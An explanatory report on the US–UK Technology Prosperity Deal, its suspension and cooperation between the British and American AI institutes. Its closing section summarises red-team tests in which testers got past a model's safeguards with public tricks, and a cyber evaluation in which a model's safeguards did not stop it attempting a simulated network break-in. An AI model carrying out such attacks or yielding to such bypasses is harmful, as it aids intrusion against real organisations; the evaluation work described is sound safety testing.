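# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 and cooperation on AI security

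## What the two governments agreed

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding that sets out what the United States and the United Kingdom intend to do together in artificial intelligence, civil nuclear power, quantum technology and a few supporting fields. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house in Buckinghamshire, during Trump's state visit. The UK government had announced it two days earlier in a press release, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, together with £31 billion of investment pledges by companies. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells from the day after the signing, points out that those pledges are not part of the deal.

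Both governments published the text online. The American copy is the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, and the British copy differs only in small points of style, according to Nuclear News' *Trump and Starmer sign much-anticipated tech deal* (2025). Lentini and Adam (2025) counted 27 commitments in *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis for the transatlantic business association BritishAmerican Business. "Commitment" is a strong word for them, because the operative verb is nearly always "intend" and the closing provisions rule out any legally binding obligation.

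Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each government has a body that examines frontier models. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 and called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

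### Artificial intelligence

The AI chapter has eight items, and the ones about science are the most specific. The longest item provides for "flagship" research programmes between named agencies. The American agencies are the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health. The British ones are the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. The programmes cover AI for biotechnology, fusion energy and precision medicine (fitting treatment to the individual patient). The agencies would build models and datasets together, fund some projects jointly and allocate time on two public computing resources, the US National AI Research Resource and the UK AI Research Resource. For example, a British team working on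 a rare cancer might train a model with American partners and apply for computing time through the existing review process. The UK government pointed to existing collections such as UK Biobank as sources of data.

It is unclear how much of this is new. NSF and UKRI have had an agreement on joint research proposals since 2023, and Lentini and Adam asked what the flagship programmes would deliver and how they would fit with that agreement.

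A second item, on how scientists work, covers automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments and software helps choose the next one, and a refreshed partnership between DSIT and the Department of Energy, which runs the American national laboratories. The third brings together NASA and the UK Space Agency to develop AI models for space science and exploration, including "lunar and Martian foundational models". Developers train a foundation model, which is a large model, on broad data so that others can adapt it to narrower jobs. Here the data would presumably be images and instrument readings, and the jobs might include mapping terrain or choosing landing sites. The AI is the new part of this work, since the two agencies have flown missions and instruments together for years.

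The wording is looser after the part on science. The governments intend to advance "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", which means light regulation and help for companies and public bodies that want to adopt AI. Rishi Sunak's government used the phrase in 2023 for its own approach to AI rules. In Lentini and Adam's view, the two countries have since swapped positions, with Washington moving from safety towards innovation and London becoming more cautious. Some companies in their business association worry, as might be expected, that British policy will stifle innovation. American officials could cite the provision if they dislike a future British AI law, but it could not stop Parliament from passing one. Hogan Lovells found nothing in the memorandum that commits either government to change particular laws or policies.

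Under the fifth item, the two governments want to promote American and British AI abroad as a "full stack" of chips, data centres and models. Officials would help to sell other countries complete packages in place of separate parts from whichever supplier is cheapest. Britain has Arm, whose chip designs go into Nvidia's processors, and a good deal of AI research, but Nvidia's chips and most of the large cloud companies are American. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, presented the whole deal in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* as the United States "exporting its world-class tech stack". On that view, Britain is at least as much a customer as a fellow exporter. Hogan Lovells also saw rivalry with China behind the policy, because China threatens Western leadership in all the priority fields, though the text never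 mentions China.

Two more items are even less detailed. Under the first, the governments will explore "opportunities for collaboration" in building secure AI infrastructure and supporting new hardware. That could lead to shared security requirements for data centres or joint work on chips, but the text names no project, and the only background Lentini and Adam could supply was the company investment announced at the same time. The second covers training workers and spreading the benefits of AI. The memorandum gives no detail on what the two countries would do jointly, though both already had their own plans. Britain's was a scheme with industry to train 7.5 million workers by 2030.

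The eighth item is the partnership between CAISI and AISI, the only one of the eight that deals with examining frontier models.

The AI chapter does not require developers to meet a safety standard, give either institute access to a model before release, or report accidents afterwards. Neither government takes on a duty to test models. The word "safety" appears in the nuclear chapter but not in the AI chapter, which uses "security" and "secure AI innovation". The memorandum commits neither side to spend anything, so the research programmes depend on what the agencies can find in their own budgets. Lentini and Adam also noted that it has no provisions on data governance or cross-border data flows, which is awkward for a deal whose most prominent project is medical research on shared datasets.

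### Quantum technology and the supporting fields

Quantum computers store information in quantum states. They may eventually solve some problems, such as simulating how molecules interact, that no ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Researchers call that point "quantum advantage", and the two governments want to reach it first.

The governments' most definite plan is a joint benchmarking taskforce for quantum hardware, software and algorithms. Makers describe their machines by different measures, so common tests would help buyers and ministries compare them. In a transatlantic "Quantum Code Challenge", researchers would look for algorithms with practical uses, and further research would apply AI and supercomputers to the same problem. The governments also plan to test quantum sensors outside the laboratory and to begin early work on technical standards so that equipment from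 the two countries can work together. An industry exchange programme would introduce quantum companies to possible users in defence, health, finance and energy.

When Lentini and Adam wrote in November 2025, nobody had published how the taskforce would work or what it should achieve. Funding was easier to identify for quantum research than for the rest of the deal, because the research agencies were already spending it. In September 2025, NSF and UKRI put $10 million into eight joint projects on quantum information in chemical systems. A separate funding call, which Lentini and Adam count as part of the deal, offered up to $500,000 to American researchers working with British quantum hubs.

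The last chapter covers supporting fields. The governments intend to do joint research on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and to promote shared priorities in telecoms standards bodies. NTIA (2025), the American telecoms agency, announced a separate memorandum with DSIT on signing day, covering this work and the security of communications supply chains. The two governments will also exchange methods for "research security", which means protecting universities and laboratories from threats such as the theft of sensitive work. They also want to make the time signals that critical infrastructure depends on more resilient, and to attract private capital to advanced technologies.

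### Nuclear power

Only the nuclear chapter of the deal contains numbers and dates. The governments want regulators to review a new reactor design within two years and to license a site within one. Getting a licence for a project had previously taken roughly three or four years, according to the UK government's press release of 15 September 2025, *Golden age of nuclear delivers UK-US deal on energy security*.

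The time saved should come from sharing the work. On the day of that release, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) signed their own updated agreement, and ONR's *International Collaboration on New Reactor Designs* (2026) describes the procedure. If both regulators are reviewing the same design, each leads on some parts and recognises the other's assessment of the rest. If one has already finished, the other reuses as much of the completed work as it can. Each still checks that the result complies with its own country's law and makes its own decision.

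It is doubtful so far that this will deliver two-year reviews. The American company X-energy has submitted its Xe-100 reactor for Britain's Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine a design before anyone decides to build it at a particular site. Ministers directed the regulators to accept it around September 2026. World Nuclear News' *X-energy submits Xe-100 for UK regulatory assessment* reported that the company expects the assessment to finish by the end of 2029, which would take more than three years. The company's estimate may prove too cautious, but the design has already undergone licensing work in America and is the sort that should gain from the new procedure.

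The other dated goal is full independence from Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The White House announced on signing day that the deal "commits the UK" to this, but the memorandum makes it a non-binding goal for both countries. The goal brings British policy into line with American law, which banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024 and allows waivers only until 2028. Replacing Russian supply requires new plants, particularly for the more highly enriched fuel that many advanced reactors need. The enrichment company Urenco is building a plant in Cheshire for this fuel, partly funded by the British government.

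Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, but it has yet to power a commercial plant. The two countries plan to coordinate fusion experiments, share facilities and data, and use AI to build better simulations. They also want similar rules for a future fusion industry. Other items in the deal include nuclear power for civil shipping and more resilient energy supplies for military sites.

### Reactors for data centres

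American officials tied the nuclear chapter to AI from the start. In the UK government's release, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of nuclear power that would "fuel the AI revolution". Only one of the five company agreements listed there was to supply data centres. World Nuclear News' *Raft of US-UK nuclear deals ahead of Trump visit* described the other four. X-energy and the British energy company Centrica planned up to 12 reactors at Hartlepool, for the electricity grid and for industrial heat on Teesside. Last Energy proposed a 20-megawatt reactor for the London Gateway port. TerraPower and the engineering company KBR agreed to look for British sites, and Urenco sold about £4 million of fuel to Radiant, a Californian reactor developer.

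The data centre project is at Cottam in Nottinghamshire, on the site of a coal power station that closed in 2019. Its partners in September 2025 were the American reactor company Holtec, the French energy company EDF, which owns the site, and the property company Tritax. They planned to open data centres drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, by the end of the decade. Small modular reactors of Holtec's design, built largely in factories and producing about 300 megawatts each, would follow in the 2030s. EDF described the work at that point as feasibility studies and early talks with investors. The site was also part of a bid to become an AI Growth Zone, an area the UK government designates for data centres and helps with planning and electricity supply.

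In June 2026 Holtec and EDF submitted a proposal for up to four reactors at Cottam and signed outline terms for a joint venture, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec and EDF submit UK SMR project proposal* (2026). Place Midlands' *Nuclear-powered launch for Cottam data centre project* counted the project among the earliest schemes under the Advanced Nuclear Framework, which the government launched that February to draw private companies into building new nuclear plants. Holtec's design has passed the second stage of the British assessment, in which the regulators found no fundamental shortfall, but a detailed review for the site is still to come. The transatlantic procedure did little to speed up the assessment, because ONR was the first regulator anywhere to reach a formal judgement on the design and so had no finished American review to reuse.

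The dates for the Cottam reactors have slipped. EDF now plans to have them in commercial operation around 2037, too late to supply the data centres that companies promised in September 2025 with any power this decade. The scheme's own data centres would open in two 500-megawatt phases from the early 2030s, so they would run for several years on electricity from elsewhere. In September 2026 NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, published *Consultation on decision in relation to application for project designation* (2026), on whether the reactors should get special treatment in the queue for grid connections. NESO thought 2037 broadly achievable and anything before the end of 2035 unrealistic, and it warned that work on the grid could delay the connection further. The reactors may sell power to the data centres under contract, but this is not settled, and they may also export to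 the grid with support from consumers.

X-energy and Centrica's Hartlepool nuclear project, which was never a data centre project, has got further with the government. On 3 December 2026 it became the first scheme endorsed in principle under the government's Advanced Nuclear Pipeline (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*, 2026). The companies still need regulatory and planning approval, and have yet to agree with the department on how to finance the reactors.

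## How much force the deal has, and why the US suspended it

The memorandum has no legal force, so either government can stop cooperating without breaking any law. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, described it as "a political and policy-level understanding" in a written answer to Parliament (*Trade Agreements*, 2026).

A treaty binds both countries in international law once it is in force. The British government normally has to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and under the US Constitution two thirds of the Senate must consent. Neither legislature voted on the Technology Prosperity Deal, and its drafters used the usual vocabulary of non-binding documents. The two governments are "Participants" rather than "parties", they "intend" rather than "shall", and the text "becomes operative" rather than "enters into force". If one government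 fails to do what it said it intended, the other can complain or retaliate politically, but it has no legal claim.

The White House used firmer language in its summary. It used the word "commits" about Russian nuclear fuel, said the deal "establishes" a research programme that the agencies had yet to set up, and left out the condition on which the whole deal depends.

That condition is in the third section of the White House text, which states that the deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" in formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, the US–UK trade framework of May 2025. The text doesn't give a start date, define substantive progress, or specify who judges it. In practice, either government can delay the deal by deciding that the trade talks have not gone far enough.

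To leave the deal, a government gives written notice and the two sides agree on an end date. If they cannot agree, the deal ends 180 days after the notice. Neither government has reported any such notice, so the 180-day period appears not to have started. The memorandum has no procedure for a suspension, so the US can keep the deal paused for as long as it likes.

### The trade framework of May 2025

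In April 2025 Trump put a 10% tariff on most British goods, with higher rates for cars and steel. The Economic Prosperity Deal of 8 May eased some of these tariffs. According to the *Fact Sheet* from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the first 100,000 British cars each year would face a 10% tariff, and Britain would open its market to more American ethanol and beef. USTR called the result an "agreement in principle", and the two sides still had to finish the provisions on digital trade, intellectual property, labour, the environment and product standards. USTR also said the US was disappointed that Britain would not fully address its Digital Services Tax, which USTR wanted removed "promptly".

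Lentini and Adam (2026) pointed out in *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal*, a review of the framework's first year, that the framework is not legally binding either. So the start of one non-binding deal depends on progress in another. They found that the framework had worked best in a few well-defined sectors. The car quota was running, tariffs on aircraft parts had gone, and each country had opened a 13,000-tonne quota for the other's beef. Talks on steel and aluminium had stalled. The two governments had achieved very little on non-tariff barriers, which are rules that keep goods out without taxing them, such as food standards and requirements to test and certify products.

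Most of the successes had come by early December 2025. The car and aircraft measures were in place, Britain had met its commitments on beef and ethanol, and the two governments had agreed the outline of a deal on medicines. A neutral reader might well have called that substantive progress, but Washington suspended the technology deal about a week later.

### The suspension of December 2025

Reports differ by a few days on when the US suspended the deal, mostly because they date different events. *Washington suspends tech deal with UK* (Gale, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that placed the suspension in the week beginning 8 December. The New York Times broke the story on 13 December. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reports that officials confirmed it on Monday 15 December, while Reuters' *US pauses implementation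 of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reports that British officials confirmed it on Tuesday 16 December. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the public account of American motives comes largely from British officials and unnamed American officials who spoke to the New York Times.

The Business Secretary, Peter Kyle, and the Science Secretary, Liz Kendall, were in Washington for trade talks the week the US suspended the deal, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. Kyle's office said afterwards that both sides had agreed to continue negotiating in January.

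The oldest American complaint was about food. British rules ban chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef, and American farmers have wanted those rules lifted for years. Washington also wanted progress on rules for industrial goods, where the May framework had promised talks on accepting each other's product tests. British ministers refused to lower food standards and have said they won't lower standards for other products either.

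The Digital Services Tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies to companies that earn more than £500 million from these services worldwide, with more than £25 million of that from British users. Britain taxes these companies' sales because they can book their profits in other countries. The tax raises roughly £800 million a year, mostly from American companies, which is why the US government considers it discriminatory. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, kept the tax in the Budget of November 2025, and City AM linked that decision to the deal's suspension a few weeks later.

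A British official rejected this explanation, telling the Financial Times in the passage that Gale quoted that "the digital services tax is a red herring" and that the two sides had reached some of the hardest issues in the trade talks. British officials had an interest in playing the tax down, since they did not want to negotiate over it, but later on-the-record evidence also supports the official's account. Kate Joseph, a trade official who had taken part in the talks, told MPs in March 2026 that the tax had "not been a big feature" of them (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). She added that Trump's circle had raised it with other parts of the British government and that it was a matter for the two treasuries. The industry association techUK, however, had told the committee that the tax was on the table. Both accounts could be true if American officials were pressing the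 point through a separate channel.

The evidence that online safety rules led to the suspension is weaker still. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and American critics see it as a threat to free speech. The New York Times listed the Act among Washington's frustrations, but Joseph told the committee that American trade negotiators had not been pushing the issue. Food and industrial standards therefore look like the main cause of the suspension, with the tax as a real but secondary grievance.

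### Talks and tariff threats in 2026

British ministers avoided the word "suspended" for months. When an MP asked in late January whether the deal had been suspended, Narayan did not answer yes or no, but said he looked forward to "resuming work on this partnership". Lloyd (2026, *Trade Agreements*) had already told the House of Lords about continuing cooperation, including the sharing of quantum research and a joint fusion venture between the American company TAE Technologies and the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

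Work on civil nuclear power restarted in January. In February the Financial Times reported that talks on the rest of the deal had resumed. Narayan told Parliament that month that regular discussions were taking place, but an MP who asked for the date of the next formal meeting was not given one.

The trade minister Chris Bryant was franker with MPs on 9 March, calling the deal "a series of chunks", some moving and others, in the Americans' own word, "paused". He gave quantum research as an example of work still moving. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, objected that witnesses had told MPs the quantum benchmarking work had stalled. Bryant responded by citing the fusion venture, which is separate from the quantum work and partly private. Two months later, Bryant wrote that "the US paused the TPD at the end of last year" and that only the nuclear part had reopened (Business and Trade Committee,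 *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade relating to further information*, 2026).

Ministers kept promoting the deal after the US suspended it. On 5 June Kyle told a conference in Brussels that it had led to £300 billion of commercial activity and that Britain should try something similar with the European Union (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). The £300 billion figure is nearly ten times the value of the company pledges announced alongside the deal.

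Meanwhile the Digital Services Tax, which British officials had called a side issue, became the centre of a much larger dispute. In April Trump threatened "a big tariff" on the UK if it kept the tax, according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In late June he threatened a 100% tariff on every country with such a tax. *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants* (Ingham, 2026) covers what this could mean for British exporters. The US Supreme Court had ruled in February that the emergency law behind the 2025 baseline tariffs did not authorise them, so Trump would need another legal basis. One candidate is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after an investigation into unfair foreign practices.

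Andy Burnham, who had suggested that a new government would enforce technology rules more strictly, replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. Days before the handover, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump's officials that Burnham would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August, after the Trump administration had warned that its threat of a 100% tariff was "not a bluff", the new government signalled that it would discuss the digital services tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026).

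Britain signalled less than some headlines suggested. According to Politico, its position was that an international agreement on taxing such companies would eventually replace the digital services tax, which has been the official British line since the tax began. Campaigners were still worried. In a letter to Burnham and the Chancellor, published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), they asked the government to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies.

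At a fusion summit in London on 14 September, the governments were due to sign a joint statement on regulating fusion and launch a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Both items closely match the fusion plans in the memorandum. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's announcement, *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026), mentions the "golden age" nuclear deal but not the Technology Prosperity Deal by name.

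A week later, as Burnham travelled to New York for a first meeting with Trump, the government announced a defence partnership on AI and autonomous systems. The partnership links a Ministry of Defence taskforce with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and its work includes protecting critical infrastructure and making the two forces' systems work together. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) found no published timetable, budget or list of projects. The suspended deal's memorandum contains no military AI programme, so the partnership is better understood as ordinary defence cooperation than as a sign that the deal had resumed.

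By late October the revival was still only "partial" (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*), and the two sides still had not agreed on the tax or on online safety. Neither government appears to have announced a full restart by early December 2026, a year after the suspension.

### Whether the memorandum ever took effect

Neither government has published a date on which the memorandum became operative, but some evidence suggests that officials treated it as operative. In November 2025 Narayan named the departments responsible for implementing it and said that they were working with American colleagues towards the first meeting of a ministerial working group. The fact that Washington "paused" implementation also implies that it had begun.

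The working group is the best test of the deal's force because the memorandum sets a deadline for it. Ministers intend to convene the group within six months of the deal becoming operative, and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. If the deal became operative when it was signed, the group was due by 18 March 2026. On 9 March, Joseph told MPs that it "has not happened yet" and knew of no timetable. In April, Narayan said that the governments were still discussing "future governance and delivery timelines". Asked again in June about the group's membership, the department said only that ministers were talking to the US administration (the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). There is no public sign that the group has met since.

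Bryant's letter of May said that the group would meet once cooperation had fully resumed, which makes little sense if a six-month deadline had already passed. It is more likely that the memorandum never formally took effect, though the text is too vague to settle this. Whether it took effect matters less to scientists than to ministers, because research agencies can work together without a memorandum in effect, and many were doing so before September 2025.

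### Does the deal let Washington bargain over British rules?

Critics argue that Britain has given the United States a new way to pressure it over its laws. Kirkwood asks whether the government will trade away its powers to regulate digital companies to get the deal back, and City AM wrote that the trade condition had given Washington room to apply pressure. The criticism holds only if Washington can withhold the deal over trade, its trade demands extend to British regulation, and Britain wants the deal enough to give way. Some critics go further and see Britain's delay of a law on frontier AI as a concession already made.

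The United States can withhold the deal, and did, but the trade condition may add less to that power than it seems to. The United States could stall any non-binding memorandum by sending nobody to the meetings. It could do the same with the technology deals it signed with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 and with Finland in October 2026, if those are also non-binding, whether or not they carry a trade condition. The British clause does give it a respectable reason for stalling, because American officials can hold the deal back and still be within its terms. British ministers, having signed it, are badly placed to protest.

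American demands clearly extend to regulation, since food standards and product rules are the core of the trade dispute. The evidence is more mixed for digital rules, which Joseph said in evidence that trade negotiators had hardly raised by March 2026. Bryant told the committee that they had not seen any connection between the dispute over standards and the suspension, but this is hard to reconcile with what British officials had told the Financial Times in December.

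It is much less clear that Britain would change its laws to recover the deal. The tax survived the Budget of November 2025, two months after the signing, so the prospect of the deal had not been enough to remove it. That Budget came before the suspension, however. Better evidence of the suspension's effect is that the tax was still in force in October 2026, ten months into the pause. Ministers have not given way on food either. The government did soften its tone on the tax in August, but it was then facing a threat of 100% tariffs on British exports, a far bigger danger than the loss of some research programmes and a working group.

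The same goes for a British "warehouse tax", which would presumably have hit large online retailers. *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that Burnham's government dropped the plan for fear of a trade war with Trump. If the claim is right, Britain does adjust its policies under American pressure, but that pressure comes from tariffs, and the technology deal adds at most a little to it.

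The government was already delaying its bill on frontier AI before the deal. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms. In February 2025, seven months before the two countries signed the memorandum, the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and AISI took its present name.

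British policy was therefore moving towards Washington's before the deal, and the deal's line about "pro-innovation" AI policy recorded a direction ministers had already taken. The deal cannot have caused the original delay. It may have given ministers another reason to prolong it, but they already had stronger ones, including the tariffs and their hopes for American investment.

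## How the US and UK AI institutes work together

The deal's clause on the two institutes covers only their cooperation with each other, such as common test methods and staff exchanges. The deal does not cover the voluntary agreements that each institute negotiates for itself with AI companies. The company that built a model decides whether an institute gets early access to it, and that company may be under pressure from its own government. AISI and CAISI could therefore agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability while AISI had no access to the newest model, and something close to this happened in September 2026.

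### What the 2025 clause changed

The two governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. On 1 April 2024 they signed a memorandum of understanding on how the institutes would work together. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists the memorandum's main points, and the table compares them with the clause in the Technology Prosperity Deal.

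| | April 2024 memorandum | September 2025 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Shared objectives on AI safety" | "A shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" |
| Methods | A shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes | "Best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models" |
| Joint tests | At least one, on a publicly accessible model | No mention |
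| Research | Joint technical research on AI safety | "Improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities" |
| Staff | The institutes would "explore" exchanges | "Exchanging talent between the Institutes" |
| Information | Sharing across all their activities, within the law and their contracts | No mention |
| Other countries | Similar partnerships, and work on international standards | No mention |

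Metrology is the science of measurement. For AI models, it means designing tests with repeatable results that different laboratories can compare. The shared approach of 2024 would also have covered much of this work. The clearest loss in the new clause is the joint test, which was the only item in either text that an outsider could easily have checked. The new clause is slightly firmer on staff exchanges.

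The research also shifted from risks to capabilities. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, promised work on "the full spectrum of risks", to society as well as to national security, in her department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The 2025 clause does not mention risk. It would cover testing what models can do either to see whether they are dangerous or to compare American models with Chinese ones.

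The 2024 memorandum probably still stands. According to the White House text, the deal is not meant to alter existing agreements between the two governments, and neither government appears to have ended the memorandum. The 2024 partnership took effect immediately, and its published terms contain no trade condition. The institutes therefore still had a basis for working together when Washington suspended the deal in December 2025. The White House announced on signing day that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, though the text shows more clearly how it refocuses the partnership than how it strengthens it.

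### Why the institutes changed their names

When British ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyber-attacks and weapons, and would not address bias or free speech. That June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while still testing systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

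On one reading, both governments narrowed the work to security and commerce, and CAISI's priorities support this. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the adoption of AI across the US economy as the first of these priorities, followed by shaping the international environment to favour American AI. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI, AISI's closest partner, could therefore also have the job of opposing a strict British AI law.

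On the other reading, the work needed a new name to continue under an administration that disliked its predecessor's AI policy. Days before the US institute's name changed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

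The testing continued, but the range of subjects narrowed, much more in America than in Britain. Since its renaming, Britain's AISI has published research on whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users and how much AI helps office workers, none of which is a security topic in the usual sense.

CAISI is also a much weaker institution than AISI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. CAISI has since published some guidance, and NIST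 lists a draft on evaluation methods as open for comment until February 2027.

That draft uses another new name for CAISI, which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order in which Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA was hurrying to obey the same order.

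### What the institutes have done together

The institutes ran their most ambitious joint tests before the deal. In late 2024 they examined two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and AISI published accounts of the tests on 19 November and 18 December. The 2024 memorandum had promised only one joint test, on a model that was already public. Each institute ran its own tests, and they pooled the findings. The tests covered biology, cyber-attacks and software development, and compared each model with earlier ones. The institutes also tried to get past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and the American testers mostly succeeded with tricks that were already public.

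Five days before Trump and Starmer signed the deal, the British institute, AISI, described newer work in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. AISI and CAISI had been looking for weaknesses in systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic and helping the companies fix them. Both companies had given AISI deep access, including to internal tools and details of their safeguards. AISI said the work showed the value of the UK–US partnership, though it was judging its own project. The post shows that the institutes were already studying the most advanced models together when the two governments wrote that aim into the deal.

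Companies deal with the institutes separately. In May 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement with each. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company will develop methods and datasets with CAISI for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately provoke failures and misuse. With AISI, it will study dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat people in sensitive situations. The last of these is closer to the old idea of safety.

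CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind and xAI at the same time. It had already renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). The agreements let government evaluators examine models before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see everything the model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Google DeepMind also has an agreement with the UK government, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which the two sides published on 11 December, within days of the American suspension.

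In their latest published joint test, the institutes assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download by 27 July. They focused on its hacking abilities and published the results on 23 July as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Their first exercise was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and scores for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% scored by GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

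The second exercise simulated a 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. The institutes could also run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. The results are better evidence of a gap between Chinese and American models than of what Kimi K3 could do to a real business.

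Kimi K3 was an easy model for CAISI and AISI to work on together. CAISI's tasks include assessing foreign AI, and AISI studies dangerous capabilities regardless of who built the model. The work also did not require any American company to hand over an unreleased product.

There is no public evidence that the trade suspension interrupted this work. The Kimi K3 test took place seven months into the suspension. AISI's publications include no joint assessment of a model between December 2024 and July 2026, but that gap began a year before the suspension. The institutes also kept meeting in an international network of similar bodies, which published shared advice on evaluation in February 2026. Neither institute appears to have announced a staff exchange, so that part of the clause may have led to nothing yet.

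### The dispute over early access

The US government began controlling who could use new American models before it turned to AISI. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, and a group of cybersecurity executives asked it to ease the restrictions (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was also dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

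Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at hacking, and the company restricts them to approved partners. AISI tested the first of them in April and found that it was the first model to complete the 32-step network attack. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times found that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) says the company declined to submit the model.

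On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to those releases.

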